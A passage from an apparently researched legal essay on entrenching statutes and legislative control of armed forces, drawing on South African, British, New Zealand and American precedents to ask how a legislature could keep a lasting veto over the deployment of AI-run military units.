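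The government still insisted that the judges were wrong, but it obeyed them. If it had held the 1953 election on separate rolls, the courts might have annulled the result in the Cape. Coloured voters therefore voted alongside white voters in April 1953, and the National Party won a larger majority anyway. During 1953 and 1954 it tried and failed to persuade enough opposition members to give it a two-thirds majority in a joint sitting.

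### Enlarging the Senate

Malan's successor, J. G. Strijdom, stopped seeking votes among the existing members. In 1955 Parliament passed two Acts by ordinary majorities. The Appellate Division Quorum Act enlarged the highest court to eleven judges, which gave the government six posts to fill. The Senate Act enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and changed how most senators were chosen.

Under the old rules, the government nominated eight senators. Each of the four provinces had eight, elected by its members of the House of Assembly and of the provincial council under proportional representation, so the minority in each province won some seats. Eight other senators represented black voters and South West Africa. The Senate Act doubled the nominated senators to sixteen, gave 22 seats to the Cape and 27 to the Transvaal, left Natal and the Orange Free State with eight each, and let the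 majority in each province choose all of that province's senators. The National Party then held 77 of the 89 seats.

The change in the voting method mattered as much as the extra seats. Before the Act the government had 94 members of the House of Assembly and either 26 or 30 senators, depending on the count, which left it 18 or 14 votes short of the 138 it needed. Every three seats added to the two houses raise the two-thirds threshold by two votes, so a government that fills all three closes the gap by only one. Closing a gap of 14 would have taken 42 new seats, and a gap of 18 would have taken 54, but the Act added only 41. The new voting method also gave the government seats that the opposition had held, which brought it to 171 votes in a joint sitting of 248, where it needed 166.

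The same arithmetic applies to the 100-member legislature in which a government with 55 seats wants to end a veto over AI-run units. If the government can create seats by ordinary law and fill them, it needs 35 new members to reach two-thirds.

According to The Spectator's *Strydom's 'Precedents'* (1955), the interior minister, T. E. Dönges, defended the plan by citing as precedents the creation of British peers in 1713 and the threats to create them in 1831 and 1911. Strauss replied that the two houses had been in conflict in each of those cases, whereas South Africa's were not. The magazine added that the 1831 dispute had been about extending the franchise.

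The opposition also complained that the new Senate would entrench the Nationalists there for five years. Dönges responded with an amendment, described in the newspaper report *South African Senate Bill*, to let a bill the Senate had rejected go for royal assent without a joint session. This would have left the new senators with little power to obstruct a later government, but it did not affect their votes on the entrenched clauses. Africa South, a magazine hostile to the government, later put the cost of the enlarged Senate at £220,000 a year and reported that four government senators had made no speeches in a session of nearly six months.

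In 1956 a joint sitting passed the South Africa Act Amendment Act with the required majority. It validated the 1951 Act and removed the Cape franchise from the protection of sections 35 and 152. The language guarantee, which protected Afrikaans as well as English, remained in force.

### Collins and Schreiner's dissent

Opponents went back to court and argued that the Senate Act was part of a single scheme to evade the entrenched clauses. In *Collins v Minister of the Interior*, decided in November 1956 and reported in 1957, the Appellate Division rejected the challenge by ten votes to one. The South Africa Act expressly let Parliament alter the composition of the Senate, and the majority held that Parliament's motive was irrelevant. The enlarged Senate was therefore lawful, and a joint sitting that included it could amend the entrenched clauses.

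The six new judges' votes did not decide the result, because the other five judges reached it by four to one, with Centlivres in the majority. The court in *Harris* had asked whether the prescribed body had voted, and in 1951 it had not. In 1956 the two houses sat together and two-thirds of their members agreed, which was all that section 152 required on its face.

Oliver Schreiner, who had sat in both earlier cases, dissented. He thought a Senate put together to produce a two-thirds majority was not a house of Parliament within the meaning of section 152.

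The text supports the majority. Section 152 had temporarily protected the provisions on the membership of the House of Assembly, so the drafters knew how to entrench a house's composition but had not done so for the Senate. Parliament had also added senators in 1936 and 1949, and nobody had treated the enlarged Senate as a different body. If motive counts, judges must decide how many new seats are too many, and a government could still enlarge the Senate for a plausible reason and wait a few years before using the new majority.

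Schreiner nevertheless had the better argument. In the High Court of Parliament case, the judges had considered what the body did rather than whether it was called a "court", and the same test applied to the "Senate" supports his conclusion. Van den Heever's principle does too, since a bare majority that could not remove the voters itself had created the votes to remove them. Beinart (1957), in *The South African Senate*, wrote that the Act's primary purpose was to let the government get around the entrenched provisions. He also described the original Senate as to some extent a guardian of the constitution and a watchdog for the unrepresented "coloured races", with equal seats for each province as a concession by the Cape. The Senate Act removed those features. In 1960, once the franchise was settled, Parliament reduced the Senate again and restored proportional election.

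Under Schreiner's approach, the judges could have accepted the new Senate for ordinary legislation but refused to count it in a joint sitting on the entrenched clauses. This need not have put them in charge of every reform of the upper house. But ten of the eleven judges declined to follow this approach, so a drafter cannot rely on judges to adopt it.

In December 1956, The Press's *Mixed Voting for Last Time* (1956) described a by-election at Uitenhage as the last in which Coloured and white voters in the Cape would vote together. The entrenched clauses had delayed the government by about five years. They failed because a voting threshold gives no protection if an ordinary majority can choose the legislators who vote. Section 152 protected the franchise and itself, but an ordinary law could still change who sat in the Senate.

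A two-thirds clause on a consent statute would therefore have to cover any bill that changes the size of the legislature or how its members take their seats, and probably the appointment of the judges who enforce it. But a minority could then block ordinary electoral reform. A less restrictive rule would exclude new seats from the two-thirds count until after the next general election. In South Africa this would only have delayed the defeat of the two-thirds rule, since the National Party won again in 1958.

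## Britain and New Zealand: parliaments with no higher law

The judges who enforced entrenched clauses in New South Wales and South Africa relied on British statutes that ranked above the local parliament. No statute ranks above the British Parliament. New Zealand's parliament was created by a British Act of 1852, but New Zealand's Constitution Act 1986 ended Britain's power to legislate for the country. A judge in either country who wants to uphold a two-thirds clause must therefore rely on an ordinary Act, and a later majority would use the same kind of Act to repeal the clause.

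### Wade and Jennings

In "The Basis of Legal Sovereignty" (1955), William Wade argued that Parliament cannot bind its successors by statute. Judges treat the latest Act of the Commons, the Lords and the monarch as the highest law. No Act can be the source of this rule, because judges would need an earlier reason to obey that Act. Wade concluded that the rule is a political fact that goes back to the conflicts of the seventeenth century. Parliament's authority rests on the rule, so Parliament cannot change it by statute. Judges can change it by changing what they obey, which Wade called a revolution, however quietly it happened. He could accept *Trethowan* because the New South Wales parliament owed its powers to a British statute.

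Ivor Jennings, in *The Law and the Constitution*, classed the rule of obedience as common law, the law judges make through their decisions. He argued that Parliament can change any common law rule, so it can change this one and provide, for example, that a bill on a given subject becomes an Act only if two-thirds of the members vote for it. Judges who then refused to apply a repeal carried by 55 per cent would still be obeying Parliament, since Parliament decided what counts as its Act. Wade answered that this is the one common law rule Parliament cannot change, because every statute depends on it, including a statute that tries to change it.

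R. F. V. Heuston developed Jennings's idea into rules for courts. Like the court in *Harris*, he started from the need to identify Parliament before obeying it. He concluded in *Essays in Constitutional Law* that judges may ask whether the right body acted by the right procedure, but never whether the subject was within its power. They could intervene on those grounds by injunction before the royal assent, as the New South Wales court had done. Geoffrey Marshall defended a similar view, working from the Commonwealth cases.

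Wade's argument shows that the rule of obedience to Parliament did not originate in a statute, but contrary to what he thought, it does not show what the rule contains. British judges might already accept a rule that they should obey whatever Parliament enacts by the procedure it last laid down. Under Hart's distinction between continuing and self-embracing sovereignty, whether they do is a question about judicial practice, and judges had little occasion to show their practice in the fifty years after Wade wrote.

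### Goldsworthy and Ekins

The Australian legal philosopher Jeffrey Goldsworthy argues in *Parliamentary Sovereignty: Contemporary Debates* (2010) that the rule of parliamentary sovereignty exists because senior officials in all branches of government accept it, so no branch can change it alone. Under that rule, Parliament may regulate how it legislates as long as it can still pass any law it wants when it wants. A requirement to use express words meets this condition, since a majority willing to state its purpose openly can still pass the law. A requirement for a two-thirds majority or a referendum does not, because it can stop a majority from legislating. Such a requirement would bind only if officials in general came to accept that it did.

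British judges already apply something like the weaker kind of requirement. In *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty*, Alison Young explains that the courts treat some Acts as "constitutional statutes", which a later Act cannot repeal by implication. Her example is an Act that gives women a right to equal pay, followed by one that sets higher pay for male firefighters. Ordinarily the later Act prevails. But if the equal pay Act is a constitutional statute, the judges will want express words, or a statement that the new pay scale applies notwithstanding the old Act. Young adds that it is often unclear how the courts decide which statutes are constitutional.

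This would help with the defence appropriation that lets a minister deploy "all available units" at his discretion. If the judges classed the consent statute as constitutional, those words would not be clear enough to end the veto over AI-run units. A majority that wanted to end the veto would have to do so openly, though a margin of one vote would be enough.

Richard Ekins, in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom*, disputes even this. The usual example of an Act protected against implied repeal is the European Communities Act 1972, which gave European law priority over British statutes, including later ones. In *Factortame* (1990), the judges suspended parts of a later Act on fishing vessels because it might have conflicted with European law. Wade called this a revolution, and Goldsworthy suggests that the 1972 Act might have imposed a manner-and-form rule. Ekins answers that Parliament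 never meant the fishing Act to override European law. The government promoting it argued throughout that the two were consistent, so in his view the judges were only giving effect to what Parliament intended.

Ekins argues that Parliament is free to enact any law except one that binds its successors, and that this freedom lets each Parliament decide for itself what to do on behalf of the British people. The Scotland Act 2016 declares that the Scottish Parliament is permanent and is not to be abolished unless the people of Scotland agree in a referendum. Ekins thinks a British Parliament that abolished it without a referendum would act lawfully but unconstitutionally, and that this constitutional limit holds because Parliament accepts it.

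The argument is strongest where a bad repeal can be undone. A Parliament that regrets abolishing a tax can restore it next year. If it gives up control of armed units, a later Parliament is just as free to legislate to take it back, but may be unable to enforce the law. Ekins could reply that a court judgment would be just as hard to enforce by then, and that the time to stop the repeal is before the vote.

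### The Parliament Acts

In one well-known case, Britain's Parliament changed how Acts are made. Until 1911 a bill needed the consent of both the elected House of Commons and the House of Lords, whose members were almost all hereditary peers. In November 1909 the Lords rejected the government's budget by 350 votes to 75, and two general elections followed within thirteen months. The Lords accepted the change in August 1911, after the government made clear that the King would, if necessary, create enough new peers to outvote them.

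The Parliament Act 1911 let a bill become an Act without the Lords' consent if the Commons passed it in three successive sessions, with at least two years between its second reading in the first session and its final passage in the third. The Lords could delay money bills by only a month. At the Lords' request, section 2(1) made an exception for any bill "to extend the maximum duration of Parliament beyond five years", which still needed their consent. This exception stops a Commons majority from postponing the next election on its own.

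In 1949 the Commons used the Parliament Act 1911 to amend that Act without the Lords' approval. The new Parliament Act cut the number of sessions in which the Commons had to pass a bill from three to two, and the minimum period from two years to one. Some lawyers doubted that the Commons could use a power to enlarge that same power. The doubt mattered more as governments relied on the shorter timetable. A House of Lords Library note links that timetable to the War Crimes Act 1991, the European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 and the Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000. The Hunting Act 2004, which banned most hunting of wild mammals with dogs, was the fourth Act to rely on it.

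### What Jackson decided

Three supporters of fox-hunting, led by John Jackson, asked the courts to declare the Hunting Act void, arguing that the Act of 1949 was void. Their case went to the country's highest court, then a committee of judges called the Law Lords, who sat in the same House of Lords that had refused to pass the ban. In *Jackson and others (Appellants) v. Her Majesty's Attorney General (Respondent)* (2005), all nine judges upheld both Acts, as had the five judges in the two lower courts.

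Jackson's counsel, Sydney Kentridge, relied on Wade's article, among other works. He argued that a true Act of Parliament has the consent of both Houses and needs no earlier statute to support it. A law made without the Lords, he said, depends on the Act of 1911, so it is a kind of delegated legislation, and a body with delegated power cannot enlarge that power unless the grant expressly allows it. Wade's own theory required this reading, because he thought no statute could change what judges recognise as an Act of Parliament, and otherwise the Act of 1911 would have done so.

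Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, rejected the argument for two reasons. First, the Act of 1911 says that a bill meeting its conditions shall "become an Act of Parliament", an expression lawyers use only for primary legislation. Second, Parliament passed the Act to restrict the Lords, not to delegate power to the Commons, which needed no new power. Section 2(1) applied to "any" public bill apart from the stated exceptions, so it covered a bill to amend the Act of 1911 itself.

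The Court of Appeal had accepted "relatively modest" changes to the procedure but thought that the Commons could not use it for fundamental constitutional change. Lord Bingham pointed out that the government of 1911 had wanted the Act in order to give Ireland its own parliament, which was itself a fundamental change. The Commons had voted down repeated attempts to exclude constitutional subjects, including the monarchy, the franchise, the independence of the judges and the composition of the House of Lords. Lord Carswell thought there might still be some implied limit, but found it hard to define.

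The judges accepted that an Act had created a second way of making primary legislation, which fits Jennings's view better than Wade's. Wade's supporters can answer that judges had accepted laws made this way for decades, and that their acceptance changed the rule of obedience. This answer is consistent, but it means that a statute can change the rule if judges accept the change, which is close to what Jennings claimed.

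*Jackson* does not show that Parliament can make legislation harder to pass, however. Goldsworthy distinguishes alternative procedures from restrictive ones. The Parliament Acts created an alternative procedure, because the Commons, Lords and monarch acting together can still pass any law they could pass before. A clause requiring a two-thirds majority is restrictive because it removes that ordinary route.

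### Removing the exception first

The exception for bills that extend the life of Parliament raised the same difficulty as the single lock. Section 2(1) protects the five-year limit, but nothing in the Act expressly protects the exception. A Commons majority might therefore pass, without the Lords, a law deleting the exception, because that law would not itself extend Parliament's life. It might then pass a second law, also without the Lords, extending Parliament to, say, ten years.

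The Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, argued that this was possible in principle, and Bingham agreed. He thought the Act allowed its own amendment, and that a clause saying otherwise "could not bind a successor Parliament." He also doubted that anyone in 1911 had meant the government to create peers if the Houses deadlocked on the point.

Lord Nicholls took the opposite view. He reasoned that an express ban on doing something in one step implies a ban on "achieving the same result by two steps rather than one". Lord Steyn, Lord Hope, Baroness Hale and Lord Carswell also thought the two-step route was closed, so at least five of the nine judges shared this view. Only Lord Bingham expressly said that it was open.

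None of these opinions was necessary to the result, because the Hunting Act did not extend the life of Parliament. Bingham called the point unnecessary for the case before answering it. Lawyers call such remarks *obiter dicta*, and later courts may depart from them. But these remarks carry unusual weight because a majority of the country's highest court made them, and a government that tried the two steps would expect to lose.

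The history gives some support to both sides. On 24 April 1911 the Commons rejected an amendment that would have excluded any "Bill for modifying this Act" from the new procedure. The amendment was in effect a proposal for double entrenchment, and its defeat suggests that Parliament wanted the Act to remain open to change. But the Lords inserted the exception for the five-year limit after that vote, and the Commons accepted it on 8 August, two days before the Lords finally gave way. The April vote is therefore little evidence of whether a safeguard conceded in August was meant to be removable by the body it restrained. Nicholls's reading, which gives the concession some value, is the better one.

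The majority's reasoning is relevant to Suber's question about the clause that guarantees American states equal votes in the Senate, which also does not expressly protect itself from amendment. Five senior judges were willing to read that protection into the British provision because the provision would be almost useless without it.

A British Act could use the exception by adding to section 2(1) "a bill to repeal or amend" the statute that requires a vote before AI-run units deploy. Both Houses and the monarch could still repeal the statute by simple majorities, so even on Wade's view it would not bind Parliament. But the Commons could not repeal it alone. At present, the Lords could only delay such a repeal for about a year. This protection has the weakness Dönges exploited in South Africa. A prime minister can recommend new peers until the Lords consent, and no statute limits their number.

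### Remarks on adding to the procedure

Some of the judges in *Jackson* also considered whether Parliament could make its own procedure stricter. Steyn wrote that if an Act required two-thirds majorities in both Houses for a specific purpose, judges could not disregard it. In a passage that Loveland quotes, Hale said that if Parliament can remove the need for the Lords' consent, it may also be able to "redefine itself upwards" by requiring a particular majority or a referendum. She left the question "for another day".

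The Law Lords Steyn and Hale clearly supported enforcing entrenchment clauses, though neither had to decide the point. Florence Oakley's article on entrenchment in New Zealand, *Does Content Count?* (2024), also counts Bingham, Nicholls and Carswell as supporters, which is too generous. The paragraphs she cites from Bingham and Nicholls explain why a court could examine the validity of the 1949 Act at all, and Bingham's remark that a ban on amendment "could not bind a successor Parliament" weighs against enforcement.

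Three judges, Steyn, Hope and Hale, also suggested that there might be limits on what even an unobstructed Parliament can do. Steyn mentioned an attempt to abolish judicial review, the courts' power to check whether the government has acted lawfully. Hope wrote that parliamentary sovereignty is no longer absolute, "if it ever was". Bingham, however, called the supremacy of the Crown in Parliament the "bedrock" of the constitution. Young notes that no British court has ever struck down an Act of Parliament, that these remarks do not bind later judges, and that they concern only exceptional cases such as an attack on the courts or the vote. Ekins argues that judges did not create the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty and are not free to undo it. Repealing the consent statute would leave both the courts and elections in place, so these remarks would give the statute's defenders little support.

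### How a court would know

A British court that accepted Hale's suggestion would have difficulty applying it, because the text of an Act does not show how large a majority passed it. Under a rule that dates from the nineteenth century, judges look only at the official record of an Act. If the record shows that both Houses passed it and the monarch assented, they will not investigate what happened during its passage. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 also forbids courts to question proceedings in Parliament. *Jackson* did not break the nineteenth-century rule, because the text of the Hunting Act showed that the Commons alone had passed it.

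Loveland's invented statute on membership of the European Union deals with this obstacle by disapplying Article 9 for any lawsuit about the statute, making the official report of debates evidence of the votes, and giving the Supreme Court power to stop a bill before assent. Any Act repealing it must also carry the humiliating title "Surrender of National Sovereignty Act". In Loveland's story, a government passes the statute shortly before an election it expects to lose, with a majority of only 50 in the final Commons vote. The new government introduces a one-clause repeal bill, which about 330 members support, but the statute requires 400.

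Loveland's imaginary court decides unanimously against the government. It calls its decision a "one-off" that does not alter sovereignty in general, and reasons that it is following very precise instructions from Parliament. The judgment shows what one constitutional scholar thinks a court could justify. It also illustrates the strongest objection to Jennings, which is that a bare majority about to leave office could write a rule that a larger majority in the next House cannot undo, and judges would enforce it in the name of obedience to Parliament.

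The Act of 1911 suggests a simpler way to prove the two-thirds vote. It requires the Speaker of the Commons to certify that a bill has met the conditions, and it prescribes special opening words for every Act made without the Lords. A consent statute could likewise require any repeal to carry a certificate of the two-thirds vote. If the certificate were missing, a court could refuse to apply the repeal without examining the debates, though it would still have to accept Jennings's view over Wade's.

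### A two-thirds rule in practice

In 2011 the British Parliament enacted a two-thirds rule of its own, which applied to calling early elections rather than to passing legislation. Until then, prime ministers could call an election when it suited them by asking the monarch to dissolve Parliament. The coalition government's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 set elections five years apart. An early election could follow a vote of no confidence if no government won the confidence of the Commons within fourteen days. It could also follow a motion supported by votes equal to at least two-thirds of all seats, or 434 of 650. Theresa May obtained an early election through such a motion in April 2017, which passed by 522 votes to 13.

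Boris Johnson had no majority in the autumn of 2019 and wanted an election before Britain left the European Union. He moved for one three times:

| Date of motion | For | Against | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2019 | 298 | 56 | 434 |
| 9 September 2019 | 293 | 46 | 434 |
| 28 October 2019 | 299 | 70 | 434 |

Each motion failed despite having far more supporters than opponents. Most opposition members abstained, because under the two-thirds rule an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

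The day after the third defeat, the government introduced a short bill that fixed an election for 12 December and needed only a simple majority. The bill left the two-thirds rule in force and treated the date as if it had been set under the Act of 2011. By then the European Union had agreed to postpone Britain's departure, and the Labour Party dropped its opposition to an early election. The Commons passed the bill in one day by 438 votes to 20, four more votes than a two-thirds majority would have required, and it became law on 31 October.

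A court challenge to this would have been hopeless. The 2011 Act's threshold applied to motions, not bills, so even on Jennings's theory Parliament had followed the correct procedure. In March 2022 Parliament repealed the Act by ordinary majorities through the Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022. The new Act restored the monarch's power to dissolve Parliament at the prime minister's request and barred the courts from reviewing how that power is used.

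The rule still delayed an election by about eight weeks, although members who abstained might have voted against one if a simple majority had been enough. Johnson could have sought an election by bill from the start, but a bill has to pass the Lords, and members can amend it. A government without a majority had reason to fear their amendments. Once the government and the main opposition party both wanted an election, the threshold no longer mattered.

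A consent statute that requires two-thirds of the legislature to approve each deployment would have the same loophole. A majority of 55 in a house of 100 could pass a one-clause Act that orders a named unit to a named place on a named day and treats the legislature's consent as given, without repealing the statute or winning the vote it requires. To prevent this, the statute would have to forbid any Act that authorises a deployment by a smaller majority. That would be a limit on legislation, which raises the dispute between Wade and Jennings again.

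### New Zealand's reserved provisions

New Zealand protects parts of its electoral law with a rule stricter than a two-thirds requirement, and politicians there have obeyed it since 1956. After the country abolished its upper house in 1950, the remaining chamber could change any law with a majority of one. The Electoral Act 1956 therefore reserved six provisions, which cover the term of Parliament, the commission that draws electoral boundaries, the drawing of those boundaries, the voting age and the method of voting. Under section 268 of the Electoral Act 1993, which now contains the rule, repealing or amending a reserved provision takes 75 per cent of all members of the House of Representatives, or a majority of the votes cast in a national referendum.

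New Zealand's Parliament passed the Act unanimously in 1956, but its members did not expect the clause to have legal force. The minister, Jack Marshall, described its sanction as moral. Members deliberately left the clause unprotected, so that a simple majority could lawfully repeal it before changing the provisions it protected. Oakley explains that they wanted to avoid a court having to rule on a repeal passed without the required majority.

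Later members took the clause more seriously. In 1975 the Speaker announced that he would apply it strictly, and ruled that an amendment carried by a simple majority had failed. The House came to regard itself as legally bound, but believed that no court could enforce the obligation because judges do not supervise its internal proceedings. The constitutional lawyer F. M. Brookfield described the protection as "very modest but nevertheless real". Voters have also used their part of the rule, refusing in 1967 and 1990 to lengthen the three-year parliamentary term.

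In *Ngaronoa v Attorney-General* (2018), prisoners challenged a 2010 law that took the vote from everyone serving a prison sentence, arguing that it was invalid because it had passed by only a simple majority. The Solicitor-General, who argued the government's case, conceded that a law passed in breach of section 268 would have no effect, and attributed this to a "maturation" of the constitution. The Supreme Court held that the reserved provision protected the voting age but did not cover the disqualification of prisoners. It therefore did not need to decide whether section 268 is enforceable, but it remarked that the "pendulum has swung in favour of enforceability".

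A concession by counsel does not make law, and every judicial statement on the point in New Zealand has been *obiter*. But the concession is good evidence on the matter Goldsworthy thinks decisive. Over sixty years, the House, its Speakers, the government's lawyer and several judges have all come to treat the rule as legally rather than morally binding, without a statute to bring about the change.

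Oakley argues that section 268 also protects itself by implication, and relies on Nicholls's reasoning about two steps. The analogy is weak because the Lords of 1911 wanted their exception to hold, while the New Zealand members of 1956 deliberately left the clause itself unprotected. A court that implied such protection would invite the litigation those members tried to avoid. A stronger argument for Oakley's position is that later members have re-enacted the clause and treated it as binding, so the intentions of 1956 may no longer settle what it means.

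### Two weeks of entrenched water

In 2022 New Zealand's Labour government was moving water services from local councils to four new public bodies. Opponents feared that a later government would sell them. A working group proposed entrenching a ban on privatisation so that repealing it would need a 75 per cent vote, but the other parties would not support this, and the bill went to the House without the clause. Oakley describes what happened next.

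On 22 November, while the House was sitting under urgency, the Green member Eugenie Sage proposed a lower threshold, under which repeal of the ban would need 60 per cent of the House or a referendum. Standing Order 270 requires a proposal to entrench to win the same majority that it would require for repeal, and the Greens chose a figure they had the votes to meet. Labour and the Greens had 74 votes against 43, about 62 per cent of the House, which was enough for a 60 per cent clause but far short of 75.

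Eight constitutional lawyers published an open letter objecting to the lack of debate and to extending entrenchment from the basic rules of the political system to a matter of social policy. The government, which still opposed privatisation, called the clause a mistake. On 6 December the House removed it by 104 votes to 10, with only the Greens against. The House later changed its rules so that a committee must first hear public submissions on any proposal to entrench, and members cannot consider one under urgency.

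The episode did not test whether the clause was enforceable, since more than 60 per cent voted to delete it. Its defenders could have said that they had won the required majority and followed the rules. The clause failed because of the fear that every government would lock in its own policies, setting the threshold at whatever percentage of votes it commanded, and that the six electoral provisions would lose their standing as a result.

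Oakley draws two conventions from this history. Entrenchment is proper only for rules that uphold representative democracy, and the threshold should be 75 per cent. She also argues that judges should enforce entrenching clauses that meet the first convention and ignore the rest. The conventions fairly describe how New Zealand politicians now behave. Her proposal for the courts is harder to accept, because judges would have to separate constitutional rules from partisan ones before deciding whether a repeal was valid, and politicians disagree about which rules are constitutional.

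A veto over AI-run military units is a borderline case for entrenchment. It keeps elected members in control of armed force, which representative government depends on, but a government that wants the units will call it defence policy. Under Standing Order 270, its supporters would need 90 votes in a House of 120 to entrench it at 75 per cent, and no New Zealand government since 1956 has held that many seats alone. They would have to win votes from the main opposition party, whose members would have voted for the veto before they had a chance to govern under it.

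## Armies that need a regular vote: the British Armed Forces Acts and the American two-year limit

The protections in New South Wales, South Africa and New Zealand matter only when a majority tries to repeal something. In Britain and the United States, by contrast, the law or the money that sustains the army expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

An expiry rule helps a legislature most where a president can veto bills. The US Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to end a permanent authority against the president's wishes, but a simple majority in either house can block the renewal of an expiring one.

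### From the Mutiny Acts to the Armed Forces Acts

James II kept an army in England in peacetime without Parliament's consent. After he fled, the Bill of Rights of 1689 declared this unlawful. Parliament could have met the consent requirement by giving permanent consent.

The regular vote began with a mutiny in 1689. Forces News recounts that the Royal Scots regiment mutinied after William and Mary had replaced James, and that Parliament then passed the first Mutiny Act, which let courts martial try soldiers for mutiny and desertion. The Act expired that November, and Parliament passed others, usually for a year at a time. Parliament let the Act lapse in 1698 and went without one for several years, but it kept paying for a small army.

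In 1879 Parliament replaced the Mutiny Acts with a lasting code of army discipline, which still needed a short Act every year to stay in force. Since the 1950s it has passed a full Act only every five years. Section 382 of the present law, the Armed Forces Act 2006, contains the expiry rule. According to the defence ministry's *Armed Forces Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (UK Parliament, 2026), the Act expires after a year unless the government extends it for up to another year by an Order in Council, a form of secondary legislation. Both Houses must approve each order, and no order can extend the Act beyond a final date about five years away, which only a new Act can change. The ministry defends the system as a compromise that gives Parliament a debate every year without the burden of an annual Act.

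### What lapses

If Parliament did not renew the Armed Forces Act 2006, the army would keep its weapons, budget and soldiers but lose its system of discipline. Westminster Brief (2025) reproduces a Commons debate in which an opposition spokesman read out the official explanation. Commanding officers and the Court Martial could no longer punish anyone for disobeying a lawful command, or for any other misconduct. Members of the armed forces would still owe allegiance to the King, "but the power of enforcement would be removed."

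Mills (2026) explains in *Armed Forces Bill 2024-26* that British soldiers have no contract of employment. They owe a duty of allegiance, which the defence ministry describes as essentially a duty to obey lawful orders. If the Armed Forces Act lapsed, a soldier who refused a lawful order would still break that duty but would not risk punishment.

If the Act lapsed in peacetime, the government would also be keeping an army without Parliament's consent, contrary to the Bill of Rights. No modern court has had to decide what the legal consequences would be.

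### The renewal due in 2026

The order that Parliament approved in 2025 keeps the Act in force until 14 December 2026. Another order could extend it only to the end of that month, when the five-year limit runs out. The government therefore introduced a renewal bill in January 2026. Clause 1 would let Parliament keep the Act in force, a year at a time, until the end of 2031. The version that reached the House of Lords in June had 55 clauses, most of them on other subjects, such as military housing and the reserves.

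In October the Lords defeated the government by 259 votes to 173 and added a standard for military homes to the bill (Forces News, *Armed Forces Bill*). On 24 November the Commons rejected at least one of the Lords' changes. The bill was still not law on 27 November, when members of the Lords were tabling motions in reply (UK Parliament, *Armed Forces Bill*, 2026).

The deadline gives the Lords more leverage than they have over most bills. The Parliament Acts let the Commons overrule them, but only after about a year, and the discipline law would expire first. The Parliament Acts do not apply to the annual orders, so the Lords could reject one outright. They probably would not let the Act lapse over housing standards, but ministers have less time to wait for them to give way.

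### The American two-year clause

In the United States Constitution, the time limit applies to the army's funding. Article I gives Congress power "to raise and support Armies" but forbids any appropriation "to that Use" for longer than two years. Military discipline rests on a permanent code, which stays in force whether or not Congress renews the funding.

Many of the framers shared the English fear of standing armies. At the convention of 1787, Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts wanted to cap the peacetime army at a few thousand soldiers. The delegates rejected a cap, which could have left the country undefended, and instead limited army appropriations to two years. Gerry objected that two years was too long. Roger Sherman of Connecticut replied that the clause permitted two-year appropriations without requiring them, and that Congress might not be in session in time to renew a one-year grant.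 Voters elect the House of Representatives every two years, so each new House has to vote on army funding.

In *The Federalist* No. 26, Alexander Hamilton argued that the two-year limit would oblige Congress "to deliberate upon the propriety of keeping a military force on foot" at least once every two years, by a formal vote in front of its constituents. He also thought that a plot to build up an army against the public would take years and would have to stay hidden through several elections. That was reasonable when an army grew by recruiting and training soldiers. A government with enough factories could enlarge an army of machines much faster, possibly between one election and the next.

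The two-year limit does not cover the navy, which Congress may fund for as long as it likes. In *The Federalist* No. 41, James Madison wrote that naval defences "can never be turned by a perfidious government against our liberties." He was thinking of sailing ships, but aircraft launched from ships, including some with no pilot aboard, can now reach cities far inland.

### Weapons outside the clause

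Two opinions by government lawyers narrowed the clause further. In 1904 the War Department wanted to pay royalties on a patent used in making guns and other equipment, and the payments were likely to continue for more than two years. Solicitor General Henry Hoyt approved the contract in an opinion published among those of the Attorney General. He held that the limit covers only money to raise and support armies in the strict sense of "support", not money for "the various means which an army may use in military operations".

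Attorney General Tom Clark relied on that opinion in 1948 when he found no legal objection to asking Congress for aircraft money that the Air Force could spend without a time limit.

There are practical reasons for Hoyt's reading. Weapons can take many years to design and build, and suppliers will not invest without some assurance of payment. Congress can also cancel unspent money, although the president can veto the cancellation. Congress usually limits weapons money to three years, or five for ships, though the opinions do not require these limits.

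The reading is harder to defend from the purpose of the clause. In 1787 a cannon was useless without gunners, and gunners needed pay and food. A limit on money for soldiers therefore also limited the use of weapons, so it made little difference whether the clause covered guns. It makes more difference once a weapon can operate without a soldier. A court could reject Hoyt's distinction for that reason, since neither opinion binds judges, but someone with standing would first have to sue.

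### A force made mostly of machines

Suppose an American army brigade costs $500 million a year, with $300 million going on pay, food, clothing and housing and $200 million on equipment. Under Hoyt's reading, Congress must renew the $300 million at least every two years. If the army replaced nine-tenths of the soldiers with machines at the same total cost, the amount needing renewal would fall to $30 million, or 6 per cent of the budget instead of 60 per cent. Congress could provide the other $470 million a year for ten years in a single Act. The two-year clause does not require Congress to approve the use of autonomous weapons, though Congress could require this separately.

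Congress would still control the $30 million, and machines still need people to maintain them. But a president could find a sum that small elsewhere. When funding lapsed in October 2025, the Pentagon paid its troops with about $8 billion in unspent research and development money, which remains available longer than money for pay. Critics disputed whether this was lawful.

Britain's expiry rule has a different gap, because the Act of 2006 deals with people, and an armed drone cannot be court-martialled. The Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) lists the Act's subjects, which include offences, the powers of commanding officers, the service courts, enlistment and pay. If the Act lapsed, a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd could refuse without fear of punishment, but a machine given the same order would carry it out as before. The lapse would affect only the people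 who command and maintain the machines. If contractors did that work, their ordinary contracts would mostly be unaffected. The drone rules in the 2026 bill do not close this gap, since they allow defence personnel to stop other people's drones near military sites.

Parliament's other yearly control over the size of the forces also applies to people, because the Commons votes on the maximum number of personnel. In Parallel Parliament's *Draft Armed Forces Act (Continuation) Order 2018 Debate* (2018), a speaker quotes a Defence Committee report that dates the House's annual votes to 1689. A government that replaced soldiers with machines would need permission for fewer personnel each year, even as its force grew stronger. According to Mills, the 2026 bill would change how Parliament authorises these numbers. They would still be numbers of people.

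The Bill of Rights itself may go further, since it forbids keeping an army without Parliament's consent and does not mention discipline. Ministers already treat it as covering the navy and air force "by extension", and James II's offence was to hold armed force without consent, so a judge could reasonably treat a large force of machines as an army. But Parliament consents by renewing the discipline law, which does not limit what the army consists of. A vote to keep soldiers under discipline would therefore also count as consent to the machines.

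Money is a better control in Britain. Along with other public spending, Parliament votes every year on the defence budget, which covers fuel, spare parts and new equipment. If Parliament refused it, a force of machines would eventually stop, though it could run on existing stocks for some time.

### Who can remove the rule

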